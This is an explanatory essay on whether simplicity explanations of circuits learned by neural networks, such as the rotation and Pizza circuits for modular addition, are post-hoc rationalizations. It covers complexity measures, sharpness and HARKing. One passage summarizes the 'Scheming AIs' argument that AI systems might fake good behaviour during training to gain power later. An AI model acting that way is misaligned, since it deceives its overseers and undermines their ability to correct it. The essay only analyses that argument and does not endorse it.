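# Whether simplicity explanations of learned circuits are post-hoc rationalizations

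## What does it mean to explain a learned circuit by its simplicity?

A simplicity explanation claims that training led a neural network to compute something in a particular way because that way was simpler than the alternatives. Such explanations come mostly from mechanistic interpretability, where researchers take trained networks apart to find out which algorithms they run. Simplicity can be measured in many ways, so a researcher who picks a measure after seeing the algorithm may be able to call almost any algorithm simple.

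A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and changes them in many small steps, each meant to reduce the loss, a score for how badly the network's outputs match a set of examples. A number called the seed fixes the random choices of a run, including the starting weights, so a new seed starts the same procedure from different weights. A circuit is the part of the trained network's weights and activations (the intermediate values it computes on an input) that carries out an identifiable computation. Training produces the circuit without anyone designing it, and the examples alone seldom determine which circuit forms, because many algorithms agree on any finite list of examples but differ on other inputs.

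### Two ways to add modulo 113

Addition modulo 113 wraps around like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers to add. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on 30% of these pairs and tested them on the rest.

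One solution is a lookup table. A full table has 12,769 entries of a little under 7 bits each, so storing it without compression takes about 87,000 bits. To fit the training data, a network needs only the 3,830 or so entries it has seen, and it can return anything for the other pairs. This is memorization, and it gives perfect accuracy on the training pairs but very poor accuracy on the rest.

The other solution turns numbers into angles. It divides the circle into 113 equal parts, so 100 becomes 318.6 degrees and 50 becomes 159.3. Rotating through both gives 477.9 degrees. Because a full turn ends where it started, this is the same position as 117.9 degrees, the angle for 37, and there is no need to subtract 113 separately.

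The networks do this at several frequencies at once. For a frequency k, the number a gets the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The first layer supplies the sines and cosines of wa and wb. The middle layers combine them through the angle-addition identity cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and its companion for the sine. The output layer then computes cos(w(a+b−c)) for every candidate answer c, which reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct c. A single frequency separates the candidates poorly. With k = 1, for example, an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998. Adding the cosines of several frequencies separates them better, because the cosines all peak together only at the correct answer and partly cancel elsewhere.

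Nanda and colleagues found the rotations by noticing that the weights were periodic. A Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, showed that the first layer's weights were concentrated on six frequencies, and later layers made significant use of five of them (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A weighted sum of those five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. The loss rose sharply when the researchers removed any one of the five frequencies, but fell by 70% when they removed everything except those five.

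That is strong evidence about what the network computes. Why training produced this computation is a separate question, and Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) complain in *Position* that most circuit research never addresses it. They say the work describes a finished model, often just a single snapshot, and that researchers rarely commit to predictions about a model before training it.

### The explanation in four premises

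Explaining the rotation circuit by its simplicity means asserting four things:

1. Several solutions were available. The table and the rotations both fit the training data, and this network could have implemented either.
2. The rotations score lower than the table on a complexity measure C.
3. Training of this kind favours solutions with low C.
4. Therefore training selected the rotations.

The last line is the conclusion, but its "therefore" makes a causal claim, so it needs evidence of its own.

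The best evidence that a rival solution was available is a network that contains it. The memorizing solution meets this standard, because the networks pass through it before they reach the rotations. In other tasks, changing the initial weights is enough to produce a rival. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 numbers, using the same data order but different initial weights. They then removed the second attention layer, one of the two stages at which the network moves information between positions in the list. Some networks still sorted perfectly, while the accuracy of the others fell to about zero, and almost none landed in between. The same training had therefore produced two different algorithms.

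Failing to find a rival solution proves less than finding one. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) looks beyond repeated runs because training many networks may turn up only one kind of solution when the procedure leans heavily towards it. Whether a rival exists also depends on what counts as a different solution. Researchers had reported two circuits for modular addition, the "Clock", which adds angles as above, and the "Pizza", which averages the two points on the circle. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of a single abstract algorithm. If they are right, Clock and Pizza are not rivals at that level of description, so there is no choice between them for simplicity to explain.

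The ranking premise requires a stated C and a score for the loser as well as the winner. Counting the network's weights will not do here, since the table and the rotations live in the same network. The size of the weights can separate them, but "size" is itself ambiguous. Under Nanda and Lieberum's *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (2022), an earlier write-up of the modular addition work, a commenter who signs as dsj gave a toy model with 101 weights. The memorizing solution M sets 100 weights to 1 and the last to 0. The general solution G sets the last to 1 and the rest to 0. Any blend of the two whose shares add up to one also fits the data. On the usual weight norm, the square root of the sum of squares, M scores 10 and G scores 1, and the lowest-scoring blend is 100/101 G. Score by the largest single weight instead and M and G tie at 1, while the lowest-scoring blend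 is half and half. (dsj later withdrew the conclusion about training that the example was meant to support. The arithmetic stands.)

The literature has many other candidates for C. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) uses the degree of a polynomial fitted to the network's function. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) surveys notions of simplicity that include low frequency, few linear pieces and little variation, and remarks that they are not identical. Description length, the number of bits needed to write a solution down, also depends on the language used.

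Evidence for the bias premise must come from outside the circuit being explained, or the argument is circular. The best-developed case concerns Boolean functions, which turn a string of yes/no inputs into a yes/no output and whose complexity is fairly easy to approximate. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reviews that work and reports a tendency towards simple functions that appears under several methods, which counters the suspicion that it comes from one compression-based measure. In deep networks with certain activation functions, the tendency fades once the variance of the initial weights passes a threshold. Those settings are unusual in practice, but they make premise 3 a claim about a particular kind of network and initialization, not about training in general.

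C must also be defined without reference to what training tends to find, or premise 3 is true by definition. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, distinguishes simplicity that adds something beyond how common a type of goal is from simplicity that is just another name for how common it is. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) makes a similar objection to a related idea, that networks generalize because generalizing solutions fill more of the space of possible weights. It argues that, as a basic explanation, this is "either tautological or ill-defined".

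The causal claim can be tested by altering the supposed bias and seeing whether the outcome changes. Nanda and colleagues trained with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Without it or some other regularizer (a device that restrains the weights), their networks kept memorizing, which supports a role for weight size. But when they instead penalized the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes many weights to exactly zero, the networks never switched to the rotations either. They speculate that the rotations need computation spread across many neurons. If they are right, a bias toward few active weights may work against the circuit that a bias toward small weights favours, even though "few active weights" is as natural a reading of "simple" as any.

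As a cause, simplicity might explain why the network uses rotations, but it can hardly explain why it uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Because 113 is prime, relabelling the numbers can turn any of these frequencies into any other, so a complexity measure that ignores labels must rank them all equally. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the choice to the starting weights rather than to any ranking by complexity. In the two-layer networks it analyses, frequencies compete inside each neuron, and the one with the largest starting magnitude and the best-aligned starting phase wins.

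### Learned first, learned finally, and generalizing better

"Networks have a simplicity bias" can mean that networks learn simple solutions first, that they end up with simple solutions, or that simple solutions generalize better to inputs outside the training data. People often conflate these claims and use evidence for one to support another.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* by Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) gives a careful version of the claim about order. It defines a simple solution as one that needs few units, where a unit is a neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head, depending on the architecture. In the cases they study, the loss falls in stages separated by long plateaus, and on each plateau a large network behaves like a smaller one. Whether these stages appear depends on the data and the initial weights.

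A claim about the end of training needs different evidence. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) used data in which a simple feature and several complex ones predicted the label equally well. Scrambling the simple feature reduced the trained networks' accuracy to about chance, while scrambling all the complex ones did not reduce it. So the networks relied on the simple feature alone. Morwani, Batra and colleagues observe in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) that such demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a feature.

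A network trained on modular addition can learn one solution first and end up with another. In the main run of Nanda and colleagues, the network memorized during the first 1,400 passes through the data, built the rotation circuit between passes 1,400 and 9,400, and shed the memorized solution by about pass 14,000. Whichever solution is ranked as simpler, this run contradicts either the claim that networks learn the simpler solution first or the claim that they end up with it. Both claims will seem confirmed only to someone who lets the meaning of "simple" shift between them.

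A bias towards simplicity does not guarantee good generalization either. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) argues that the bias helps only if the data come from functions that are simple in a similar sense, and that it will probably hurt on more random data. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) use the example of a classifier that sorts water birds from land birds by checking the background for water. This simple rule fails on a duck in a field. In their account, more data can move a network off such a shortcut, but still more can move it to a complex rule that is fragile in a different way. Gatmiry and colleagues found both kinds of failure in near-identical set-ups. When the task was sorting, networks that used both attention layers coped with longer lists and single-layer solutions did not. When the task was finding the smallest number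 in a list, the pattern reversed.

### The post-hoc worry

The modular addition networks learned rotations, and the simplicity explanation is that a rule stays the same size however many examples it covers. If they had learned lookup tables instead, simplicity could have explained that too, because a table needs no trigonometry, has one step, and is what training reaches first. When C is a post-hoc measure, one chosen or adjusted after the winner is known, premise 2 can hardly be false. Premise 3 then seems plausible because of the general reputation of simplicity bias, which researchers may have established for some other measure, and the conclusion follows whatever the network did. An explanation that would have fitted every outcome may still be true, but the circuit the network learned is no evidence for it.

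Nanda and colleagues use "simpler" loosely in an appendix to their paper, under a heading that marks the discussion as speculative. They write that networks favour "simpler" solutions (the quotation marks are theirs) and that "memorization complexity scales with the size of the training set" while the complexity of the general solution stays constant, so the two must cross. They give no measure for this complexity, which seems to be a count of stored facts. They then say that weight decay favours simpler solutions, which makes simplicity a matter of small weights. Finally, they allow that memorization is not necessarily the simpler solution, and claim instead that the general solution has smaller weights when training loss is held equal. In comments under the 2022 post, Nanda uses a different term, saying that what matters is whether generalization is a "more efficient" solution.

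Their final version is much better than their first. Anyone can measure the weights of both solutions at equal loss, and premise 3 has a mechanism because weight decay acts directly on weight size. But they arrived at this version after they had already found the rotation circuit, and the stored-facts measure and the weight measure might rank solutions differently on the next task.

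## Can almost any circuit be made to look simple?

Nanda and colleagues moved between two measures of simplicity, stored facts and weight size, but researchers have many more to choose from. To call a circuit simple, a researcher has to pick a language for writing down the solution, a quantity to count, and a description of the circuit to count it in. Each choice can reverse a ranking of circuits by simplicity, though some reversals require far more contrived choices than others.

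### The choice of language

The most general measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object in a stated programming language. For a language U and an object x,

K_U(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x },

where U(p) is whatever the program p outputs. The object could be a text, an image or the complete table of a function's outputs. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, since no program much shorter than the list itself will reproduce it.

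Changing the language changes the number, but only within a limit. If U and V are both general-purpose languages, someone can write an interpreter for U in V, which is a V-program that reads and runs U-programs. Put that interpreter in front of the shortest U-program for x, and the result is a V-program for x. The same works in the other direction. So there is a constant c, which depends on the two languages but not on the object, such that

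|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x.

This is the invariance theorem. For very long objects the constant c hardly matters, so people often leave the language unstated. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith doubts this is always safe, because it is unclear when c is small enough to ignore.

It can matter a great deal when the objects are small. The full addition table modulo 113 takes roughly 87,000 bits to write out, but its Kolmogorov complexity in Python is far lower, because the expression (a + b) % 113 generates every entry. A table of the same size filled with random answers almost certainly has no such shortcut, because there are far fewer short programs than tables. Fewer than one table in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the table itself, so the random table is almost certainly about as complex in Python as a table of that size can be.

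We can also define a language, Python-T, that is Python plus one symbol, T, which stands for the scrambled table. In Python-T the scrambled table takes one symbol to write while addition still takes a formula, so the scrambled table is simpler. The invariance theorem holds between Python and Python-T but doesn't prevent this reversal, because a Python interpreter for Python-T has to contain the table, which makes c about 87,000 bits. The same trick reduces an ordinary lookup table for addition, or any other circuit, to a single symbol.

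Nobody would seriously propose Python-T, but real languages differ in the same way on a smaller scale. A signal-processing language may offer the Fourier transform as one command, which makes a circuit of rotations short to write, while a database language makes lookups short. Switching languages can change the gap between two objects' description lengths by at most 2c, so if c is 10,000 bits, a switch could reverse a gap of 500 bits but not one of 80,000. And c may well be larger, since even a ten-kilobyte interpreter takes 80,000 bits.

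Some people nonetheless suspect that simplicity is objective and that different measures track it imperfectly. Carlsmith calls this view "simplicity realism". He grants that the measures often agree, but notes that this could have many explanations and does not assume the view is true. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) go further and deny that there is any encoding-independent fact about which individual functions are simple.

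### The choice of quantity

Another drawback of Kolmogorov complexity here is that it depends only on the outputs. A complete lookup table and a perfect rotation circuit give the same 12,769 answers, so they have the same Kolmogorov complexity in every language. To rank the circuits, a researcher has to score the computation itself.

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger measures simplicity by asking how long the network's algorithm would be if someone rewrote it in a language such as Python. Carlsmith calls this "re-writing simplicity" and contrasts it with "parameter simplicity", which depends on how many of its parameters (roughly, its weights) the network uses for the job. The two measures can differ. In Python, repeating a step a hundred times takes only a few more characters than doing it once. An ordinary network that passes its input through each layer once needs a hundred sets of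 weights to do the same.

Carlsmith prefers parameter simplicity, partly because it avoids the arbitrary choice of a programming language. It is also plausibly connected to training, since parameters that one computation does not need can be used for another that lowers the loss. He leaves open exactly how to count the parameters.

His own estimates show how much depends on the answer. One argument for expecting AI systems to scheme, that is, to behave well in training so as to gain power later, is that almost any goal can motivate scheming, so training could pick a very simple one. A system that behaves as intended needs a more complicated goal, such as honesty. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes at most a million parameters, and a one-parameter goal would save at most 999,999. But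 a schemer has to understand honesty anyway, so on this view the simpler goal saves only the extra parameters needed to point to a concept the model already has. With 2^50 concepts to choose from, a pointer needs 50 bits or fewer on average. At one parameter per bit, the estimated saving for the same two goals falls from about a million parameters to about 50.

Counting parameters can also miss complexity altogether. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of the curves sin(αx), which have a single adjustable number, α. Such a curve can serve as a classifier that labels a point "plus" where the curve is above zero and "minus" where it is below. Setting α = 1011π gives the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 the labels minus, plus and minus. Multiplying the points by α gives 101.1π, 10.11π and 1.011π, and the sine is negative when the whole number before the decimal point is odd and positive when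 it is even. The 1s in the tens and thousands places therefore make the first and third points minus, and changing the digits of α produces other labels.

The family has infinite VC dimension, meaning there is no limit to the number of points it can label in every possible way. It is a lookup table that stores its entries in the digits of one number, so its parameter count is only 1.

Another popular quantity is sharpness, which measures how fast the loss rises when the weights move away from a trained solution. It is linked to simplicity through description length. If small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, a few digits per weight are enough to write the solution down. But Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that several common versions of sharpness can change while the function stays the same. They considered networks of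 rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number α also multiplies its output by α. So one can multiply the weights before it by α and divide the weights after it by α without changing the network's outputs.

A network with one ReLU and two weights, both equal to 1, turns the input 1 into the output 1, which is the right answer. Raising the second weight by 0.1 changes the output to 1.1, a squared error of 0.01. A network with the weights 10 and 0.1 gives the same output as the first for every input, but raising its second weight by 0.1 changes the output to 2. The squared error is then 1, a hundred times as large as in the first network.

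For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Dinh and colleagues proved that a suitable α makes the steepest curvature of the loss arbitrarily large, provided there is some curvature to begin with. Some researchers instead define flatness as the volume of the region around a solution in which the loss stays nearly constant. By that definition, every solution is infinitely flat except degenerate ones with a layer of zeros, so it can't be used to rank the others by flatness.

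Training need not produce anything like these artificially rescaled networks. Weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which is 100.01 for weights of 10 and 0.1 but 2 for weights of 1 and 1, so it would pull the rescaled weights back towards equality. Researchers have also redefined sharpness so that rescaling does not affect it, but this did not make it a reliable guide to generalization. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, found that sharpness tracked training settings such as the learning rate more closely than it tracked generalization. In several cases the sharper solutions did better on unfamiliar kinds of data. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that networks trained with regularization often reach sharper minima than those trained without it and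 still perform better. It treats sharpness as a reflection of the learned function's complexity, which the task may require.

### The choice of description

Before anyone can score a circuit, somebody has to say what the circuit is. Even for modular addition, researchers disagree.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, which mixes information from different positions in learned proportions. In others, the researchers fixed the proportions, so the layer pooled the two inputs. Both kinds usually placed each number a on a circle at the angle wa, with w now equal to 2πk/59. The researchers concluded that the two kinds did different things after that step.

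The Clock is the rotation algorithm of Nanda and colleagues. It has to multiply the coordinates of the two points together, and its score for a candidate answer c is

cos(w(a+b−c)).

The Pizza averages the two points. Their midpoint is

cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)),

so all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre of the circle, and the lines for the different sums divide the disc into slices. The factor in front can be negative, which moves the midpoint to the other side of the centre, so the network needs a way to ignore the sign. Absolute values provide one. Because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, they also double the half-angle. The Pizza's score for c comes out as approximately

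|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

The extra factor is a weakness. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. Networks compensate by using several frequencies. One network that Zhong and colleagues examined scored 32.8% when they kept only one circle and 91.4% when they kept three. When they isolated one circle in the same network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the outputs and the Clock formula for about 75%.

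Either the Clock or the Pizza would be easy to explain by its simplicity. The Clock has the shorter formula and works equally well for every pair of inputs. The Pizza avoids multiplication and needs only absolute values, each of which two ReLUs can compute.

*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken et al., 2025) argues that both kinds of network implement the same algorithm. The paper studies all the neurons that share a frequency as one group. The input to each first-layer neuron is close to a wave in a plus a wave in b, cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ), with no product of the two. The paper proves that if the shifts φ and ψ match within each neuron, the group encodes the point (cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb), which is twice the Pizza's midpoint. If the shifts are independent, the group encodes a torus, the surface of a ring, in four dimensions. The Clock's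 circle cannot appear in this layer under these assumptions.

Their experiments covered 703 trained models. Networks with learned attention and networks with fixed attention had nearly the same distribution of shifts, concentrated where the two match. The researchers also downloaded a network that Zhong and colleagues had presented as a Clock. Within one frequency group, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed the Pizza's disc.

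This does not quite settle the matter, because the theorem assumes the two-wave form and the disc describes only the first layer of neurons. Zhong and colleagues had relied partly on how the final outputs respond to small changes in each input. The responses to the two inputs had a similarity of 99% in their fixed-attention network and 33% in the other. Whether such a difference means that two networks run different algorithms depends on what counts as an algorithm.

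McCracken and colleagues describe the solutions at a still higher level, as a single abstract algorithm they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 on division by 7 and 10 on division by 13. In their account, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates that lie close together on its circle, and combining the frequencies leaves one. They liken the variants to two versions of a search algorithm, one built on a linked list and the other on a queue, which share the same idea but compile to different code.

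At this level the Clock and the Pizza are equally simple, and complexity depends mainly on the number of frequencies, which in their experiments grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. In the terms of Zhong and colleagues the two differ, and comparing them requires weighing multiplications against absolute values. If only the outputs count, a complete lookup table is as simple as either. The disc and the torus raise the same problem, because the disc takes two dimensions instead of four, but networks with the torus reached the final circle in fewer layers. A researcher who may switch levels after seeing the circuit can usually find one at which the learned circuit looks simpler than the alternatives.

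### Tools that favour simple descriptions

Methods for finding circuits can bias the description towards simple features before anyone compares it with a rival. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report two properties of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. By the end of training, the networks reported both correctly on every new list. Yet the easy property explained far more of the variation in activity in the last layer before the output, where both properties have the same role. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) puts the shares at over 50% for the easy property and about 5% for the hard one.

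Many methods treat variance as a sign of importance. Principal component analysis, for example, keeps the directions in which activity varies most. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two directions in one of their networks, its output was still perfect for the easy property but no better than chance for the hard one. Improving on chance took at least four directions. Anyone who plotted the top two would have seen two tidy clusters and might have concluded that the network did something very simple. Lampinen and colleagues expect a similar bias in sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting activity into interpretable features, because these are trained to reconstruct the activity, and capturing the parts that vary most reduces the error most.

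Part of the gap comes from the order of learning, since it narrowed when the researchers taught the hard property first. It vanished when they also counted every pattern of the four relevant inputs. A network can compute whether a sum is odd in several ways, so it can spread that work over directions that a search for the finished answer will miss. The bias has exceptions. In one experiment, residual networks (image networks with connections that skip layers) gave more variance to an object's shape than to its colour, although they learned colour more easily.

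This worry applies less to the rotation circuit that Nanda and colleagues found, because the loss fell when they removed everything except its five frequencies. If a complicated low-variance remainder had been useful, the loss should have risen.

A simplified description can also match a network closely on familiar inputs but fail on unfamiliar ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. They then replaced parts of the trained networks with simpler versions, in one case by reducing the vectors that control the second attention layer to four dimensions. This simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On unfamiliar arrangements, its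 predictions often differed from those of the original, which was still almost perfect.

Another stand-in put all the attention on a single position. It was faithful except on strings with deeper nesting, where it did slightly better than the original. It would therefore lead a researcher to overestimate the network, whereas the first simplification would lead them to underestimate it. The researchers also found gaps between stand-ins and originals in larger models that complete computer code.

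A description may therefore be short because it describes a different function from the one the circuit computes. To compare two circuits fairly, researchers have to hold both descriptions to the same accuracy on the same inputs, including inputs unlike the training data. Otherwise they can make any circuit look simpler by tolerating more error.

### What the word "simplicity" adds

Why do simplicity explanations sound convincing when there is so much room for choice? Sterkenburg and colleagues offer an answer to a related question about why networks that fit their training data perfectly still do well on new data.

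The classical explanation concerns the capacity of a class of functions, meaning how flexibly the class as a whole can fit arbitrary labels. If the capacity is finite, with enough data every function in the class will probably have about the same error on new examples as on the training examples. This theorem holds however complicated the individual functions are. For example, a class of only two scrambled tables has very low capacity, though each table takes 87,000 bits to write.

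Large networks have too much capacity for this theorem to help, since they can fit even images with random labels. Recent explanations therefore focus on the individual function. On these accounts, training picks a function that fits the data and is also smooth, has small weights, or has a short program, and this function generalizes because it is simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the inference from simplicity to generalization. They know of no theorem that supports it for individual functions as the classical theorem does for classes. They argue that the word "simplicity" is now used in place of a theorem, which makes a substantive assumption about which functions are good look like an application of Occam's razor.

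Some guarantees do apply to individual networks, such as those for networks that compress well. But these guarantees depend on a prior, a weighting of the possible functions, and are strong only when the functions that fit the data compress well under it. They therefore still rely on an assumption, which is built into the prior.

The missing theorem matters less for circuit selection. A claim that training selected a circuit requires a link between the measure and the training process, but it doesn't require the circuit to generalize. Such a link exists for some measures. Sterkenburg and colleagues mention a proof that, for linear regression, stochastic gradient descent (the standard training method) picks the smallest-norm solution that fits the data.

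Their complaint about the name does apply here, because when different measures share a name, people can mistake evidence about one for evidence about another. A useful check is to replace "simple" with the measure it stands for. "Weight decay favoured the rotations because they fit equally well with smaller weights" still sounds plausible, since weight decay acts on weight size. "Training favoured the rotations because they take few characters in Python" sounds much weaker, because nothing in training depends on Python. Sterkenburg and colleagues add that even someone who appeals to small weights has to say why small weights in this particular parametrization should matter, so the choice of language is itself part of the bias.

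### How far the architecture settles the language

One reply is that a circuit's simplicity can be measured in the network's own primitives, such as weighted sums, ReLUs and attention, instead of in Python. The measure can also account for the optimizer, which reaches some weights more easily than others. This rules out a language like Python-T, because no ordinary network has a scrambled table built in.

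Zhong and colleagues supply some evidence for this reply. They trained many networks with varying proportions of fixed and learned attention. By their measures, networks with mostly fixed attention learned the Pizza and those with mostly learned attention learned the Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between the two. That makes sense if networks use whatever operations their components can easily compute, since attention can multiply, as the Clock requires, and ReLUs can take absolute values, as the Pizza requires.

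But a list of primitives does not specify how much each one adds to a circuit's complexity, for example how many ReLUs one multiplication is worth. In these experiments that number varied with the width of the network, because wider networks needed a larger share of learned attention before the Clock took over. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention. This is reasonable, but they are explaining a boundary they had already plotted. If the boundary had moved the other way, someone could have said that wider representations give attention more to multiply. The relative complexity of the primitives also does not explain why only about a third of their one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles at all. And if Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice", then the complexity of multiplication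 is being used to explain a tendency these networks never had.

The architecture does not settle which quantity to count either. The weights 1 and 1 and the weights 10 and 0.1 can compute the same function in the same architecture, but they differ in norm and sharpness. The optimizer gives a reason to count whichever quantity it penalizes, which under weight decay is the sum of squared weights. Some measures, such as prequential code length, go further and use the learner itself as the description language.

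Scoring circuits in the network's own terms can also narrow the apparent gap between them. The rotation algorithm takes only a few lines in Python, which provides sine and cosine functions. A standard transformer has no sine unit and must store the values as weights. For five frequencies and 113 numbers, that means 1,130 values at the input and as many again at the output. At 8 bits each, these values take about 18,000 bits, while the answers to the 3,830 training pairs take about 26,000. At 12 bits each, the values take about 27,000 bits, slightly more than the answers. This rough count ignores the middle layers and the bits needed to match each stored answer to its pair, so it does not show which circuit needs fewer bits overall. A full comparison would also require deciding how precise the weights need to be, which the architecture does not determine.

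## Why does it matter whether the measure was chosen before the result?

The architecture and optimizer don't fully determine how to measure simplicity, so a researcher has some choice of measure and can make it before or after seeing the circuit. Philosophers of science have argued since the nineteenth century about whether the order matters. They call it prediction when a theory came before the result it fits, and accommodation when someone built the theory to fit a known result. William Whewell thought that a true theory should predict phenomena as well as account for them. John Maynard Keynes, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary".

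An example from Lipton (1998), in *Cambridge Contributions*, makes Whewell's side seem obviously right. One boy shoots an arrow at a target on a barn and hits the bull's-eye. His brother shoots at a bare barn and then paints a bull's-eye around his arrow. Choosing a complexity measure after the circuit is known looks a lot like painting the target after the shot.

Lipton nevertheless rejects the usual argument from this picture, because it confuses the theory with the theorist. Suppose a researcher claims, after finding the rotation circuit, that training favours small weights. If the network had instead learned a lookup table with larger weights, that result would have counted against the claim no matter when the claim was first made, although the researcher would then have claimed something else. When the measure was chosen therefore matters only indirectly, as evidence of how the researcher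 arrived at it and how many other measures were available.

### The price of choosing afterwards

A likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the prior odds on the hypothesis by this ratio gives the odds after the observation.

Suppose training could produce either of two circuits. If a simplicity measure C governs training, it ranks the circuit that training produces as simpler with probability 0.9. If C has nothing to do with training, that probability is 0.5. When a researcher names C in advance and the prediction is correct, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so someone who started at even odds should now think C governs training with probability 64%. If the prediction is wrong, the ratio is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and the probability falls to 17%.

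Now suppose the researcher sees the circuit first and may then cite any of five measures, which rank circuits independently. If none of them is related to training, all five fail to fit with probability (1/2)^5, or 1 in 32, so at least one fits 97% of the time. If one of the five does govern training, all five fail to fit with probability 0.1 × (1/2)^4 = 0.00625, so at least one fits 99.4% of the time. The ratio is 0.994/0.969, or about 1.03, which raises a 50% probability that one of the measures governs training to 50.6%. About 23 such successes would provide as much evidence as one success with a measure named in advance.

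| Independent measures available | Some measure fits by chance | Some measure fits if one of them governs training | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 1.80 |
| 2 | 75% | 95% | 1.27 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 97.5% | 1.11 |
| 5 | 96.9% | 99.4% | 1.03 |

The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of prediction, because 1.8 is the ratio for "C governs training" and 1.03 is the ratio for "one of these five does". A researcher who believed only that one of the five mattered, and named one at random beforehand, would succeed with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58. That gives a ratio of 1.16, which is modest but still much better than 1.03.

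Real measures are also correlated. If all five always agreed, they would amount to a single measure and the ratio would return to 1.8, though a success could not show which of the five mattered. If they formed two independent groups, with perfect agreement within each, the ratio would be 1.27. The ratio falls to exactly 1 if two measures always rank circuits in opposite orders, because one of them will fit any result. Counting stored facts and counting steps come close to this for modular addition, since the rotations need fewer stored facts and the lookup table needs fewer steps.

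Most of the loss comes from not reporting the measures that failed. Suppose the researcher reports the results for all five measures, and each was equally likely beforehand to be the one that matters. A measure that fits then contributes 1.8 and one that misses contributes 0.2, and the likelihood ratio for the hypothesis that one of the five governs training is the average of these values. Four fits out of five give 1.48. A single fit gives 0.52, which is below 1 and so is evidence against the hypothesis. A researcher who truthfully writes "the circuit is simpler by measure C", but omits four measures by which it isn't, can therefore make a result that should lower confidence in the hypothesis appear to raise it.

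Kerr's *HARKing* (1998) named a related practice, "hypothesizing after the results are known" (HARKing), which Kerr defines as presenting a hypothesis suggested by one's results as if one had held it all along. *When Does HARKing Hurt?* distinguishes this form of HARKing from two others, searching the literature afterwards for a hypothesis that fits and leaving out hypotheses that failed. Bell and Kampman (2021) point out in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* that HARKing in machine learning can extend to the choice of performance metric or dataset.

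Kerr suspects that HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known) does more harm than good, but Rubin (2019), in *The Costs of HARKing*, challenges the twelve potential harms Kerr lists. An openly labelled guess is not HARKing, since readers know to discount it.

### Fudging and overfitting

If a researcher picks one of five simplicity measures after seeing the result, a reader who knows all five can correct for the choice. Correcting is harder when the researcher has adjusted a measure until it gave the desired answer, because there is no list of alternatives to count.

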